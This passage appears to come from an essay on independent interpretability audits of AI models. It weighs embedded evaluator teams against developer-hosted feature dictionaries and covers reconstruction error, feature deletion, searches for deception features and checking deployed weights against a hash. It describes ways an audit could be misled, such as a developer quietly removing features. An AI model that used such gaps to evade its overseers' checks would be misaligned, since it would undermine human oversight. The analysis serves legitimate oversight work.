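The longest argument could be over what to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For a dictionary, the team can easily avoid some of this conflict by describing the layer as two-thirds of the way through the model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and omitting the width. But it has to report the reconstruction error, the number of dead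 features and the failed steering tests, because readers can't judge the rest without them.

Companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This protects secrets, but it would restrict the few people who know how to train large dictionaries. It would also prevent one team from running the same study on Claude and GPT models side by side, although comparisons between companies are among the most useful work outsiders could do.

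Finally, the team needs to agree with the developer on what happens to the dictionary after the team leaves. The finished dictionary is a file of about 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but is of little use without the model's activations. Unless the developer agrees to host it, other researchers could not repeat any of the team's experiments.

### Using the developer's own dictionary

A developer could train the dictionary in-house and let approved researchers use it through an interface. Anthropic already has dictionaries for some of its models. Hosting one would be cheap, because scoring 131,000 features adds about 3% to the cost of running a model of Kimi K2's shape.

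Structured access would settle some questions that an embedded team leaves open. A hundred researchers could check whether the Mythos Preview feature labelled "security bypass" is also active on ordinary security manuals, and repeat one another's tests. With an outside team's dictionary, everyone else has to trust a few people who worked under a confidentiality agreement. A second team could not check that dictionary feature by feature by training its own, because two training runs often share fewer than half their features.

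Users of the interface can't tell whether the developer removed features before release, as Goodfire did with its Llama dictionaries, or tried several dictionaries and published the one that made the model look best. If they search for deception and find nothing, the cause could be the model, the training text, the size of the dictionary or deliberate deletion. An embedded team that trains its own dictionary can rule out deletion and examine the other causes.

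Developers could combine embedded access with a shared feature dictionary. An embedded team could spend a few weeks auditing the developer's dictionary, which would cost less than building a full one. It would measure reconstruction error on texts the developer had not seen, inspect the list of removed features, and train a small dictionary of its own for comparison. The developer could then open the audited dictionary to other researchers, who would know roughly how much to rely on it.

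Outside researchers can't easily confirm that the model they study is the one customers use. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file of weights, and an embedded team can check its copy against that code. But customers receive only text, so they can't check which file produced it. The best available test is to send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers, which would catch a different model but might miss a small update.
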